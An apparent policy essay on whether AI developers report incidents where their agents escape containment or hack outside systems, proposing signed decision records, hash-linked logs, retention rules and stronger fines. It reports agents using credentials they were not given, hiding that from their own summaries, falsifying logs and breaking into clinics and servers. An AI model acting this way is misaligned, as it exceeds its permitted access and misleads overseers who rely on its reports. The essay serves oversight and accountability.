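No experiment seems to have tested whether people forgive silence more readily when a lawyer recommended it. The nearest evidence is a game by Coffman, described in *Is there an omission effect in prosocial behavior?*, in which third parties punished players less for taking money through an intermediary than for taking it directly, even though the intermediary could not refuse. A lawyer who recommended silence had more influence than that intermediary, so the advice might reduce blame more. But outsiders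 may see the lawyers as part of the company. A written request for advice also proves that somebody thought the event might be reportable, so the company would find it hard to claim later that nobody realised.

### Silence after the harm

In the railway story, the bystander could have prevented the death, but a report cannot undo a break-in. If nothing else goes wrong, people may think the silence caused no harm. According to Cushman and Young, people judge omissions leniently mainly because they see them as weaker causes of what follows. This is probably the strongest reason to expect the public to be more lenient towards a missing report than participants were towards the button press.

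The difference disappears if the silence leads to a second harm. Suppose an AI agent breaks into a clinic through a flaw in booking software that 200 clinics use, and the agent's developer says nothing. Six weeks later, criminals get into another clinic through the same flaw. The developer knew the second clinic was in danger and could have protected it by sending a warning, so it is in much the same position as the bystander.

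In one of the classic stories, Ellen witnesses a car accident. Most of the students in the experiments by Spranca and colleagues thought it less bad for her to keep quiet than to lie to the police. People can therefore be lenient about withheld information as well as about a failure to rescue. No version of the story included a record of Ellen's silence, so the experiments don't show whether a record would have removed the leniency.

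A developer, however, built the agent and chose its task, whereas Ellen did not cause the accident and the bystander did not set the train in motion. Jonathan Baron, one of the psychologists behind Ellen's story, thinks leniency towards omissions varies too much to be a necessary part of morality. His chapter on business ethics, *Do no harm* (1996), reports that the share of people who show this leniency ranges from zero to over 90%, depending on the story. In unpublished data, nobody was lenient towards someone who planned a crime with another person and then failed to prevent it. Over 90% were lenient when someone failed to shoot one prisoner and three others died as a result. A developer does not plan its agents' break-ins, so it is not like the criminal, but people may still have little sympathy for silence from the company that created the danger.

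### A duty to speak

The bystander in the railway story had no special duty to protect anyone, whereas a reporting law gives the developer a duty to inform an authority. *Social Roles and the Moral Judgment of Acts and Omissions* (Haidt and Baron, 1996) describes experiments that varied the relationship between the wrongdoer and the victim. They might be friends or strangers, and one might be the other's superior or equal. Participants judged a harmful act, such as lying, to be worse than an equivalent omission, such as intentionally withholding the truth, but the difference was smaller when the wrongdoer had a role with more responsibility.

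In one of the stories, a person selling a car fails to mention a potential problem. According to Baron, participants judged this silence worse when the buyer was a friend, but they judged a lie about the problem almost equally bad whoever the buyer was. The closer relationship narrowed the gap between their judgments of silence and lying, although the seller left no record of having chosen to keep quiet.

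A clear legal duty might do the same for a developer, and the record would then have less effect on how people judge the silence. If people already think that breaking a reporting law is nearly as bad as lying to the regulator, proof that the company chose to break it cannot make them much harsher. The record would still be important evidence, because without it the company can claim that it never noticed the incident.

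A friendship is not the same as a legal duty, though. Baron argues that duties to act almost always arise from voluntary, often implicit, agreements. You can sue your own doctor for failing to tell you about a worrying blood test, but not another doctor who happened to see the result on a table. If the public thinks this way, it may be harsher towards a company that promised to report incidents by signing the EU's Code of Practice than towards a Californian developer bound by a rule it never accepted. Handfield and colleagues cite supporting evidence that people blame a plant's death on the person who had promised to water it.

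Baron also gives a practical reason for placing the duty on the seller, who knows about the defect and can prevent the harm more easily than the buyer. This reason fits AI developers well, because they have the logs and the victim often doesn't know that an AI agent was involved.

A mandate also changes what counts as normal. *Is there an omission effect in prosocial behavior?* describes a bargaining experiment by Cox and colleagues in which recipients punished selfish choices less often when the selfish option was the status quo. Silence is the status quo where no law requires reports, but once a law does, a company that says nothing is departing from what people expect.

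Haidt and Baron thought that people judging someone in a responsible role focus more on the outcome than on whether the person broke a prohibition. If so, the public may judge a developer harshly when its failure to report left a hospital exposed, but care little when it failed to report an escape that harmed nobody, even if the law plainly required both reports.

In the known cases, either the law did not require a report or it was unclear whether it did, and few people reading about a hacked company will know what the law says. Some will assume that companies must report hacks. Others will hear the company say that the law did not require a report and conclude that the company did nothing wrong.

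Without a law, people in different countries may also disagree about whether a duty exists. In a study Baron describes, students in India were more likely than students in the United States to say that a rare potential bone-marrow donor was morally required to help, even if the patient was a stranger on the other side of the world. People in different countries may therefore react differently to a developer that does not warn a foreign victim.

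### A button press and a written reason

Pressing a button shows that someone made a choice but not why. An entry in a company's files can also give the reason, which could make the public more lenient or harsher.

Suppose an entry reads, "Agent reached our package server only. No outside system affected. Below the legal threshold. Review again if the logs show more." A reader might disagree with the decision but would see that somebody had looked into the event and was prepared to reconsider. Another entry might read, "Probably reportable. Wait until after the launch." This is much worse than pressing the useless button, which could have been the result of panic or confusion.

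The Japanese organ-donation study found that people rated a refusal to donate as more moral when the person had recorded it. Participants did not think refusing was wrong, so the result probably applies best to incidents that developers are not legally required to report. If the law requires a report, a well-written reason for not filing one may look like an excuse.

Readers also have to decide whether to believe a company's reason for not reporting an incident. The company knows that an inspector or a court may read its files, so it has an incentive to record a respectable reason. An entry dated before anyone outside the company knew about the incident is more convincing than an explanation given after a journalist calls. There seems to be no experiment on how much either kind of reason affects blame.

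### Who can see the record

In the railway story, everyone judging the case knew about the button press. But a company's decision record is normally private, and even reports to an authority are mostly confidential. If evidence matters because it helps others to join an accusation, as the researchers propose, a record that only an inspector can read should have little effect on public condemnation.

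A confidential record could still have a large effect on the company, because an inspector has the legal power to investigate and can accuse it without public support. The company could therefore be fined while the public judges it as if no record existed, unless the authority published its findings.

Victims may not need the record either. In the game where players could take money by letting a clock run out, the people who lost the money judged this about as wrong as taking 90 cents. *The Omission Strategy* (DeScioli, Christner and Kurzban, 2011) also reports that participants in all roles expected victims to punish the two choices about equally.

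The comparison is not exact, because victims got nothing when the clock ran out and 10 cents when the taker pressed the button. That slightly worse result may have cancelled out some leniency toward takers who let the clock run out. The comparison still suggests that the hacked organisation will care mainly about what happened to it and how long it went without a warning. A record of the developer's choice would matter more to people who were not harmed, such as voters, journalists and legislators.

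### Judging a company

The stories about omissions concerned individuals, and people tend to be harsher towards organisations. In Hans and Ermann's *Responses to Corporate Versus Individual Wrongdoing* (1989), participants read a story about harm to workers in which either a corporation or an individual was responsible. They held the corporation to a higher standard of responsibility and judged it more reckless and more morally wrong, although the actions were identical.

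Later research found the same for other kinds of misconduct. Stanford GSB describes six experiments by Jeffrey Pfeffer and Arthur Jago in which people read short news-style accounts of offences such as lying about a rival or failing to pay taxes. Participants judged organisations to be less ethical than individuals who did the same amount of harm. One account involved silence, with a couple discovering a termite problem in a property they had bought that the seller had not mentioned.

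An AI developer should therefore expect more blame for keeping quiet than an individual would. But a record might not add as much blame for the developer as it did for the individual in the railway story. *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* argues that people pay less attention to mental states when a group causes harm, and often hold the group liable even if none of its members intended the injury. A record matters largely because it proves what somebody knew and intended. If the public already holds the company responsible whatever its staff intended, this proof may add little blame.

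The form of the record may also affect how outsiders judge a company. *Attributing Mind to Groups and Their Members on Two Dimensions* found that people see tightly unified groups as more able to plan and act, and suggests that misconduct by such companies would cause more outrage. A single entry signed by the chief executive might make the company look unified in its decision. Emails in which engineers argue for a report and managers resist might lead outsiders to blame the managers and admire the engineers.

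People also blame those in charge more than their subordinates. Willemsen, Newen and Kaspar (2018), in *A new look at the attribution of moral responsibility*, gave 209 people a story about a manager and a technician who discuss a cheaper spare part that will increase emissions. Neither of them cares about the environment. In some versions the manager made the decision, and in others the technician did. Participants blamed the manager more than the technician in both cases, and blamed the manager about as much whoever had decided. They blamed the technician slightly more when the technician had decided, which narrowed the gap. In that case they also thought the two had caused the harm to a similar extent, so causation cannot explain the remaining gap.

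An executive who leaves the reporting decision to an engineer or a lawyer may therefore get little protection from public blame, even if the record names somebody else. But the manager in the story took part in the conversation. An executive who never heard about the incident is in a different position, and people would probably want to know why nobody had told the executive.

The law may also affect where the public directs its anger. Fischer and Presta note that the main American law against hacking requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation. They conclude that companies mostly bear no responsibility when their agents break out and hack. If nobody can punish the company for the break-in, critics may focus on its failure to report it, which is easier to describe as a human decision.

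### The closest match

A developer's silence is most like the button press when the developer knows about an incident, has a clear duty to report it, and documents the decision not to, especially if somebody remains in danger and the document becomes public. People would then probably condemn the silence about as much as a lie to the regulator. But the duty and the danger might produce most of that reaction even without a record, in which case the button experiment would explain only part of it.

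No known case from 2026 meets all these conditions. OpenAI left a hole in Australia's Medicare portal open for about a month after learning of it, like the bystander who left the train on its course. However, no Australian law required a notice, and the known documents show when OpenAI learned of the breach but not that it decided to hide it. The analogy is weaker for Google's Gemini because an outside laboratory ran the test, no law clearly required a report, and nobody has published a record of Google choosing to stay silent.

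### An experiment on recorded silence

No published experiment appears to test how people judge an AI developer that decides not to report an incident. The nearest study, *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, concerns blame for the harm itself. It found that people who see more of a mind in an AI system blame the system more and the company less. If its agent carried out a break-in, a developer might therefore escape some blame by describing the agent as cunning or wilful. This should help less with a failure to report the break-in, because the agent was not responsible for reporting it.

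A direct experiment could use the clinic example. Every participant would read that an agent broke into a clinic, that the developer found out two weeks later and decided not to report it, and that criminals later got into a second clinic through the same flaw. Each participant would read one of the five versions in the table. Half of each version's readers would be told that a law clearly required a report, and the other half that no law did, making ten groups.

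| Version | What an investigator finds | What it would test |
|---|---|---|
| Unrecorded silence | Nothing in the files about the decision | The starting level of blame |
| Record without a reason | An automatic entry with the time at which managers closed the case without a report | Whether evidence of the choice increases blame |
| Record with a careful reason | The same entry, plus a note that staff feared a leak before the clinics had fixed the flaw | Whether a good reason reduces blame |
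| Record with a selfish reason | The same entry, plus a note that a report could disrupt a product launch | Whether a bad reason increases blame |
| False statement | A letter telling the authority that no incident took place | How people judge the equivalent act |

Everyone would know from the start that the company had made a deliberate decision, and the software would create the entry without anybody pressing a button to confirm the choice. If the automatic entry still increased blame, the reason could not be that it revealed the company's intentions or that people were reacting to an extra action. The original button experiment could not separate these explanations.

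Participants should rate the break-in and the silence separately, because anger about one may affect the score for the other. They should also recommend a fine, because acts and omissions have often differed more in punishment than in ratings of wrongness. Researchers could also ask whether participants would expect other people to support a public accusation. If the record increases blame by making an accusation safer, it should also make participants more likely to expect that support.

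The sample would have to be large. The 2020 repeat of the tennis and witness stories found a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations between acts and omissions. About 80 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a record effect of that size. Testing whether a legal duty changes the effect requires more people, because the test compares two differences. If the record had this effect only when there was no duty, the experiment would need about 155 people per group, or 1,550 in all. If the duty halved the effect, it would need about 620 per group, or 6,200 in all.

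The participants should also resemble the public whose reaction the experiment is meant to predict. People who prefer clear social hierarchies tend to judge corporate wrongdoing less harshly, whether they are liberal or conservative (Dolan, 2025, *Why are some people less outraged by corporate misdeeds?*). A sample with too few of them could make the public look more hostile to developers than it is.

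If the automatic entry raised blame to the level of the false statement both with and without a legal duty, the prediction about AI developers would be well supported. If it did so only without a duty, because people already condemned breaking the law as harshly as lying, a record would matter under reporting laws mainly as proof. If recording a careful reason lowered blame below the level for unrecorded silence, that would mean honest developers can benefit from writing their decisions down. The experimenters could test whether secrecy changes these results by telling some participants that anyone can read the file and others that only the regulator can.

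## Keeping a record of each decision not to report

None of the AI reporting rules described so far clearly requires a developer to write down why it decided that an event was not reportable. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers to document serious incidents, so the requirement no longer applies once a provider judges that an event was not serious. California's duty also covers only incidents that qualify. An authority that receives no reports therefore cannot tell whether developers are assessing events carefully or not at all. At the August 2026 hearing on the Hugging Face attack, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local.

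A decision record would help to answer questions about an unreported event. It is a dated entry showing that somebody assessed the event, what they decided about reporting it, and why. American law on medical devices and European law on personal data already require something similar.

### Medical devices

Medical device makers in the United States must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about deaths and serious injuries that their products may have caused. They must also report a harmless malfunction if a recurrence would be likely to cause or contribute to death or serious injury, so the rules cover some near misses. A firm does not have to report an event if a person qualified to make a medical judgment, such as a doctor or a biomedical engineer, could reasonably conclude that it falls outside these categories. The firm must then keep the information that person used, according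 to the copy of the rules on CustomsMobile.

Section 803.18 of the federal regulations (eCFR, *What are the requirements for establishing and maintaining MDR files or records*) requires medical device manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals to keep a file on each event. The file must include "all documentation of your deliberations and decision making processes" on whether the event was reportable. FDA staff may read, copy and verify the files at any reasonable time. A manufacturer must keep them for two years or for the expected life of the device, whichever is longer.

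Read literally, this wording requires little documentation from a firm that settles the question in conversation. FDA's *Medical Device Reporting*, a guide for inspectors, mostly closes this gap by stating that the file must record the decision itself, including a decision not to report.

Inspectors also take a sample of complaints that the firm did not report, plus records from one other source, such as repair reports or returned goods, and search them for events that the firm should have reported. If they find one, they establish why the firm did not report it. An adequate reason might be that the event turned out to involve another manufacturer's device. If the firm missed the event or has no adequate reason, inspectors may record a significant failing.

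There is less evidence about what these inspections find. Devine, a consultant who writes for the trade site MedTech Intelligence, quotes two FDA observations about one company. One concerned its duty to report deaths and serious injuries, and the other its inadequate written procedures for reporting. The two are plausibly related, since a firm without a proper way to assess events will miss some. But one company's case cannot show how often inspectors disagree with a recorded decision, which is what a legislator copying the rule would most want to know.

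### The data breach register

Article 33(5) of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires organisations to document every personal data breach. They must record the facts, the effects and the remedial action in a register, which the national data protection authority can check during an inspection, according to a summary by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2025). The duty applies whatever the organisation concludes about the risk, as an article on JD Supra points out, so even a breach too minor to report must be recorded. Poland's data protection authority, UODO, explains in *What kind of the personal data breach shall be entered* that it may ask for the register, which must allow it to verify compliance.

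In 2020 Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined Twitter €450,000 for notifying a breach late and documenting it inadequately. Twitter's documents did not contain enough information for the commission to check whether the company had met its duty to notify.

Article 33(5) does not expressly require a record of the reason for not reporting, although European regulators' guidelines recommend one. The device rule does cover the reasoning. An AI law could combine the two rules, requiring an entry for every event that meets a broad definition and a report only for those that meet a narrow one. A developer could not then avoid making an entry just by concluding that an event was not reportable. NIST's October 2026 guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, already defines control incidents and near misses broadly.

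Some room for judgment would remain, because the federal definition covers only "significant" uninstructed actions. There could be too many entries if every attempt to cheat on a closed test needed its own, but one entry could cover many similar runs if it included the number of runs and the location of the logs.

### A sample entry

Suppose a developer is testing an unreleased agent on bookkeeping tasks, in a closed copy of an accounting system. The agent finds a password in a settings file and uses it to open a second test server. The entry might look like this:

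| Field | Entry 2 |
|---|---|
| Times | Event: Monday 1 March 2027, 02:14. Automatic alert: 02:20. Engineer read the alert: Tuesday 2 March, 09:05. Decision: Wednesday 3 March, 16:30 |
| System | Unreleased bookkeeping agent, version 0.9, test run 8841 |
| What happened | The agent used a password it was not given to open a second test server. Its closing summary did not mention this. It reached no outside system. |
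| Test applied | The four kinds of critical safety incident in California and New York law |
| Decision | Not reportable |
| Reason | Nobody was hurt and nobody took model weights. The agent did not touch the logs we use to monitor it. We have no evidence that it left out the password to get round our controls. |
| Doubts | The engineer who read the alert thinks the omission may have been deceptive. We have not yet checked other runs. |
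| Evidence | Full log of run 8841, kept for five years |
| Signatory | Head of safety testing, by name |
| Review date | Thursday 4 March 2027 |

The entry records four times because delay can occur at any stage. Hoefer counts at least three clocks in the case of the false tip to the Philadelphia police, and a single date would not show where the delay occurred. In this entry, the alert went unread for almost 31 hours, which a regulator might well ask about.

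The review date also affects whether the company can still report on time if it changes its mind. If the engineer already knew enough at 09:05 on Tuesday to reasonably believe that the event qualified, New York's 72 hours would end at 09:05 on Friday. A review on Thursday would leave time to report, but one two weeks later would not.

A company's lawyers would most like to remove the line about doubts, but it is also the most useful line to an inspector. The decision depends on whether the agent deceived its developer, and the line shows that somebody thought it might have. If the entry listed only the reasons not to report, it would be hard to tell whether somebody wrote it to justify a decision already made.

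### Making later changes visible

A company could alter an entry like this after a journalist called. To make such changes detectable, it can link the entries using digests. A digest is a short code that software calculates from a text, and changing even one character of the text gives a different code. Each entry's digest is calculated from both its own text and the digest of the entry before it. According to *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a system for recording agents' work, this idea began with Haber and Stornetta's method of time-stamping documents, and Certificate Transparency, a public logging system, later applied a related design at internet scale.

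In a simplified example, software turns the text of each entry into a three-digit number. An entry's digest is the last three digits of the sum of that number and 7 times the previous digest. Entry 1 concerns an agent that tried to reach a blocked website. Entry 2 is the sample above. Entry 3 is Thursday's review, which found the same omission in six other runs and changed the decision to "report".

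| Entry | Number from its text | Calculation | Digest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 412 | 7 × 0 + 412 = 412 | 412 |
| 2 | 275 | 7 × 412 + 275 = 3,159 | 159 |
| 3 | 638 | 7 × 159 + 638 = 1,751 | 751 |

On Thursday evening the company sends 751 to an outsider, such as an auditor or the authority, who notes the date. Months later, someone at the company deletes the engineer's doubt from entry 2, which changes the entry's number to 285 and its digest to 169. The digest of entry 3 is then calculated from 7 × 169 + 638 = 1,821, whose last three digits are 821. An inspector who repeats the calculation gets 821 where the outsider has 751, and knows that someone has changed the file.

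In this toy example, the person who altered entry 2 could easily hide the change by rewording entry 3 until its number fell from 638 to 568, which would bring the last digest back to 751. Real digest functions produce codes so long and unpredictable that nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same code.

Someone outside the company needs to hold the digests, because a company that kept them all itself could alter entry 2, recalculate everything after it and present a consistent file. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that a log run by the operator may show tampering, but everyone still has to trust the operator. That paper and *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) both record digests on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls. The first paper accepts that a trusted time-stamping service could do a similar job. For a few entries a day, emailing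 the digests to an authority would be enough.

The outsider should keep every digest it receives, since a company could otherwise replace 751 with 821 and call it an update. Sending digests often also limits backdating. If the company sends one every evening, it can invent an entry for earlier that day but not for last month, so an inspector can be confident that a reason dated 3 March existed on 3 March.

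### Events that nobody entered

Linked digests show that nobody changed the entries, but not that the company entered every event. Suppose the company had never written entry 2. Entry 3 would then follow entry 1 directly, and its digest would be 7 × 412 + 638 = 3,522, which reduces to 522. The company would have lodged 522 and the inspector would calculate the same number, so the check would pass.

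*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) makes the same argument formally. Leaving out a forbidden action changes neither the signed entries nor the lodged digest, so the file looks the same as if the action had never happened. The paper cites an experiment in which researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications in logs kept by the software that runs an agent. A linked log that the software kept about itself revealed none of them, while a log kept outside the software revealed all 28.

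A file of decisions has the same weakness, because the company that might want to leave something out also writes the entries. As a remedy, monitoring software could open an entry whenever it raised an alert, and the company could close the entry only by recording a decision. Staff would then have to explain each alert or leave its entry visibly blank. This would not help with events that the software failed to flag, such as the false police tip.

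To find events that a company left out of its file, an authority needs a source that does not depend on the file, as FDA inspectors have. AI companies hold plenty of suitable material. An article from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, describes how companies gather user complaints, bug reports and notes of model flaws without calling them incidents. An inspector could sample these, along with records from outside evaluators and from organisations that AI agents had reached, and check the file for matching entries. This would find only some of the missing entries, but a company that could not predict the sample would risk being caught each time it left out an event.

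### Keeping the logs behind the entries

An entry's usefulness depends on the evidence it refers to. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what an agent's log should include so that an investigator can work out why the agent misbehaved: its instructions, any outside information it received, its written reasoning, its actions, and the times and model versions. The paper recommends that developers put redacted logs in incident reports and keep complete ones for investigators who ask.

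Deciding how long to keep the logs is harder. Ezell and colleagues suggest a default period that the developer extends if an investigation is needed or if the agent has risky tools, such as access to bank accounts. In 2025 Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its policies. Thirty days is reasonable for private conversations but would be far too short for test runs, given that the Medicare breach went unnoticed for about 54 days.

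The security company Manifold has compiled 59 public incidents in which agents did harm that their operators had not intended. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the median time from an agent's first action to public disclosure in these incidents was 70 days. The data does not include unreported incidents. A minimum retention period of several years for training and evaluation logs therefore seems justified.

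Storage cost is unlikely to be the obstacle. At $20 per terabyte a month, roughly the list price of ordinary cloud storage, keeping the 50 petabytes that The Straits Times gives for OpenAI's review would cost about $1 million a month, roughly what the company spent on the review every two days. If OpenAI had deleted the data to save that money, the Medicare breach would have gone undiscovered.

Developers currently choose largely for themselves what to keep. GovAI recommends that reporting laws specify which data developers must preserve. The federal guidance is more detailed but voluntary. It covers model weights, intermediate versions saved during training, network logs, and actions that the developer's controls blocked, according to National Law Review. Blocked actions are often the best evidence of what an agent was trying to do, though they are easy to dismiss as successes of the controls.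 NIST has not yet adapted its general advice on managing logs to AI, but is studying whether to update it, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

Logs are not enough if the agent can write to them, as the falsified logs in the Hugging Face case showed. The federal guidance advises developers to place monitoring systems and logs out of agents' reach. The decision record should therefore cite a log from the network or the host machine wherever one exists, rather than rely only on the agent's account of its work.

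### Tracing an agent to its developer

An organisation that finds an AI agent intruding in its systems has to find out whose agent it is before anyone can look up the right file. This was difficult in both the Hugging Face and the German wiki cases. GovAI recommends requiring more reliable attribution of agents. Published accounts are little help, since only 12% of the disclosures in Manifold's data included the exact model and version.

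NIST advises routing any network access an agent needs through a monitored gateway. If a victim supplied the time of an incident and the address of the computer the agent contacted, the developer could search the gateway's records and trace the traffic to a particular run. This is better than relying on agents to identify themselves to the sites they visit. Self-identification would work for an agent that is behaving normally, but an escaped agent could leave the label off.

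The Hugging Face agents show the limit of this too, since they got out through a machine that already had internet access, so the developer would have to log outgoing traffic from its whole research network. It would also need a contact point for victims, and the federal guidance calls for channels for affected third parties to send information. The developer should add an entry to the decision file for each enquiry, even if it concludes that the agent was not its own. Otherwise a company could turn a victim away and leave no record of the enquiry.

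### Who can see the record

Different readers could see different parts of the file and so reach different conclusions about an incident the developer did not report.

| Reader | What they could see | What they could conclude | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Entries and logs for their own work | Whether the stated reason matches what colleagues knew | Decisions made elsewhere in the company |
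| Outside auditor | All entries and a sample of logs | Whether the reasons hold up, and whether events are missing from the sample | Anything outside the agreed scope |
| Authority | Everything, on request | Whether the law required a report, and when the developer knew | Events that left no trace in any record |
| Affected organisation | The part of an entry about its own systems, with the dates | How long the developer knew before warning it | Whether others were affected |
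| Public | Yearly totals of events assessed, reported and not reported | Whether the developer assesses events at all | Whether any particular decision was right |

An auditor's conclusions depend heavily on who sets the scope. According to Mission Local, METR and Redwood's investigators agreed not to examine whether OpenAI had acted appropriately given what it knew and when it knew it. A decision record is meant to answer that question, so an audit with the same limits would reveal little about a missing report. A law requiring audits of these records would have to prevent the developer from excluding that question.

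The authority is in the best position to use these records, particularly when outsiders discover an incident. Suppose volunteers find an agent's messages on an abandoned website. The authority can look for a matching report, and if there is one, the developer did not hide the incident from it. If the developer instead recorded a decision not to report, the authority can judge the reason. If there is neither a report nor a recorded decision, it can check whether anyone read an alert, which helps to distinguish a failure to notice the incident from concealment.

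The public would learn much less, and nobody has tested whether seeing a record of decisions not to report would change how harshly people judge a developer. Yearly totals of events assessed and reported would still be useful. If one company assessed 400 events and reported none, while a similar company assessed 12 and reported three, journalists could reasonably question both, though the first might have assessed more events because it looks harder for them.

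### Trade secrets, security and candour

Most entries need not reveal how a developer's systems work, though developers will object that a file of their failures would. The sample entry describes what an agent did without explaining how the developer trained it, and the sensitive material is mostly in the logs.

Linked digests also let a company show one entry without the others. To check entry 2 in the toy example, an inspector needs its full text, but only the digest of entry 1 (412) and the number of entry 3 (638). The calculation still ends at 751, without the inspector reading the other two entries. *Agent Flight Recorder* applies the same principle to agents' logs, encrypting their contents by default and letting the operator disclose events individually.

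The security objection is stronger. An entry may describe an unpatched vulnerability in someone else's system, so a file of such entries would be valuable to criminals. An authority that collected every developer's file would be an even larger target. It would be safer for each developer to keep its own file and send the authority only digests, which reveal nothing useful about the contents. Inspectors could then read entries on the developer's premises. Ezell and colleagues propose similar on-site access for investigators who need to examine a model. Security doesn't justify withholding an entry from the owner of the vulnerable system, though, because the owner needs it to fix the vulnerability.

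The most difficult objection is that people write less when they know others will read it. Hoefer's warning about plaintiffs applies to decision records too, and Devine reports that some device makers feel they are admitting guilt by filing a report. Neither measures the effect. The device rules have been workable for years, but the files may still not be candid, because a firm can satisfy an inspector with a dull, defensible sentence.

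Fixed fields would make the records a little more candid. An engineer who has to fill in a line headed "Doubts" must either write something or state that there were none, and a false "none" is riskier for the engineer than a blank. Inspectors could also compare entries with the messages staff exchanged at the time and notice when a bland entry followed a heated argument. Some staff would respond by arguing on the phone instead. The record would then contain less than an engineer would like, but it would still show the time, the decision and the name of the person responsible.

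The federal guidance does not address legal privilege, which protects confidential legal advice from disclosure. The National Law Review article suggests running investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate to preserve it. If a company handled every reporting decision this way, an inspector might find no reasons in the file. A law can avoid this by treating the entry as a business record that the company must keep, separate from any legal advice. The lawyer's memo could stay private, but the company would have to give its own reason, signed by someone who had seen the evidence.

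## Penalties for silence and protection for candid reports

A decision record can prove that a developer chose not to report an incident. The developer has more reason to worry about that proof when the penalty for silence is large relative to what it expects to lose by reporting. Under the American state laws, a company that considered only money would often stay silent.

### The fines

California's SB 53, as passed in 2025, requires every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents, but the fine for failing to report, in section 22757.15, applies only to large frontier developers. These are developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A smaller company that trained a model above the computing threshold and hid an incident would break the law without risking this fine.

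New York and Illinois copied this arrangement, according to the New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*. New York's fines were originally ten times higher, at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Legislators cut them to bring the act closer to California's law, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains.

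| Law | Whom it can fine for not reporting | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Large frontier developers | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act, from 2027 | Large frontier developers | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois, SB 315, from 2027 | Large frontier developers | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| EU AI Act | Any provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |

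The EU figures come from Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). The €15 million limit is higher than the 3% limit for companies with a turnover below €500 million, so smaller developers in Europe still risk a substantial fine. A company with a turnover of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million in the EU, while California's maximum is $1 million, or 0.005% of its turnover.

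The state fines for unreported incidents are low even compared with other penalties in the same laws. Illinois will charge a large developer $1,000 a day for operating without a current disclosure statement, a form that mostly lists the developer's owners, addresses and contacts. After 1,000 days the developer would owe $1 million, the maximum fine for a first unreported critical safety incident.

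California also sets the same maximum fine for failing to report an incident as for making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. Most people in the omission experiments would have punished the false statement more. A developer that hid an incident and then lied about it could be fined for each.

### When reporting pays

Suppose a developer cares only about money. Let C be the cost of reporting an incident, p the chance that somebody discovers an unreported one, F the fine, and L everything else the developer loses on exposure, such as customers and lawsuits. It reports if

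C < p × (F + L).

In a hypothetical case, reporting an incident costs a developer $20 million. If the fine for silence is $1 million and discovery is certain, the developer reports only if exposure would cost it more than $19 million on top of the fine. If the fine is $600 million, it reports once the chance of discovery passes 20 / 600, or about 3.3%, even if exposure would cost it nothing else.

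The $19 million condition is easier to meet than it looks, because a developer caught hiding an incident would usually face the same lawsuits and lost business as one that reported it. If those losses come to $20 million either way, a developer certain of being caught would report. The states' difficulty is that discovery is far from certain, as the Medicare breach and the German wiki showed.

| Fine | Reporting pays if exposure costs nothing else | Reporting pays if exposure also costs $20 million |
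|---|---|---|
| $1 million (California; first violation in New York and Illinois) | Never | Chance of discovery above 95% |
| $3 million (later violations in New York and Illinois) | Never | Above 87% |
| $30 million (New York's original maximum for later violations) | Above 67% | Above 40% |
| $600 million (EU, turnover of $20 billion) | Above 3.3% | Above 3.2% |

These figures are based on the unrealistic assumption that discovery always leads to the maximum fine. If only one discovery in ten led to the full $600 million, the expected fine would be $60 million. With a further $20 million lost on exposure, the threshold would rise from 3.2% to 25%. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expects the EU to issue more corrective orders than major fines in its first year of enforcement. He thinks an order to stop using a system until the company can prove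 compliance might hurt more than a fine. Such an order would increase L in the formula.

If no law required a report, F is zero, which is the case for most of the known incidents of 2026 and possibly all of them. The developer in the example, which would lose $20 million whether it reported the incident or was exposed, would then never gain by reporting.

A reporting cost of $20 million is plausible for the largest companies, because one report can lead to demands for a search of everything else. OpenAI's review of its old runs costs more than $500,000 a day, so it would reach $20 million within 40 days. Infobae's *OpenAI enfrenta una nueva citación judicial por los riesgos cibernéticos* (2026) reports that the review could last for months, because OpenAI is reconstructing its agents' activity month by month.

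The calculation leaves out conscience, professional pride and the wish to warn a victim, all of which make people report even when it isn't in their interest. It also treats the company as a single decision-maker. An executive whose bonus depends on a launch next month may care much less about a fine three years later than the shareholders who would pay it do.

### The companies that disclosed

As of late July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed containment failures, according to KQED. It pointed out that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developers did not mean they had none. cash.ch's *Kalifornien verklagt OpenAI wegen Hacking-Attacken* notes that Google and Meta models had also entered other companies' systems during tests. Until that became known, OpenAI and Anthropic took nearly all the criticism.

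OpenAI has also faced most of the legal action. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena on 24 August. By the start of October, Iowa was leading a group of 15 states seeking information from the company about Hugging Face, according to CNA's *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*. California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes the subpoena that followed as part of a broader inquiry into incidents and risks involving OpenAI's models.

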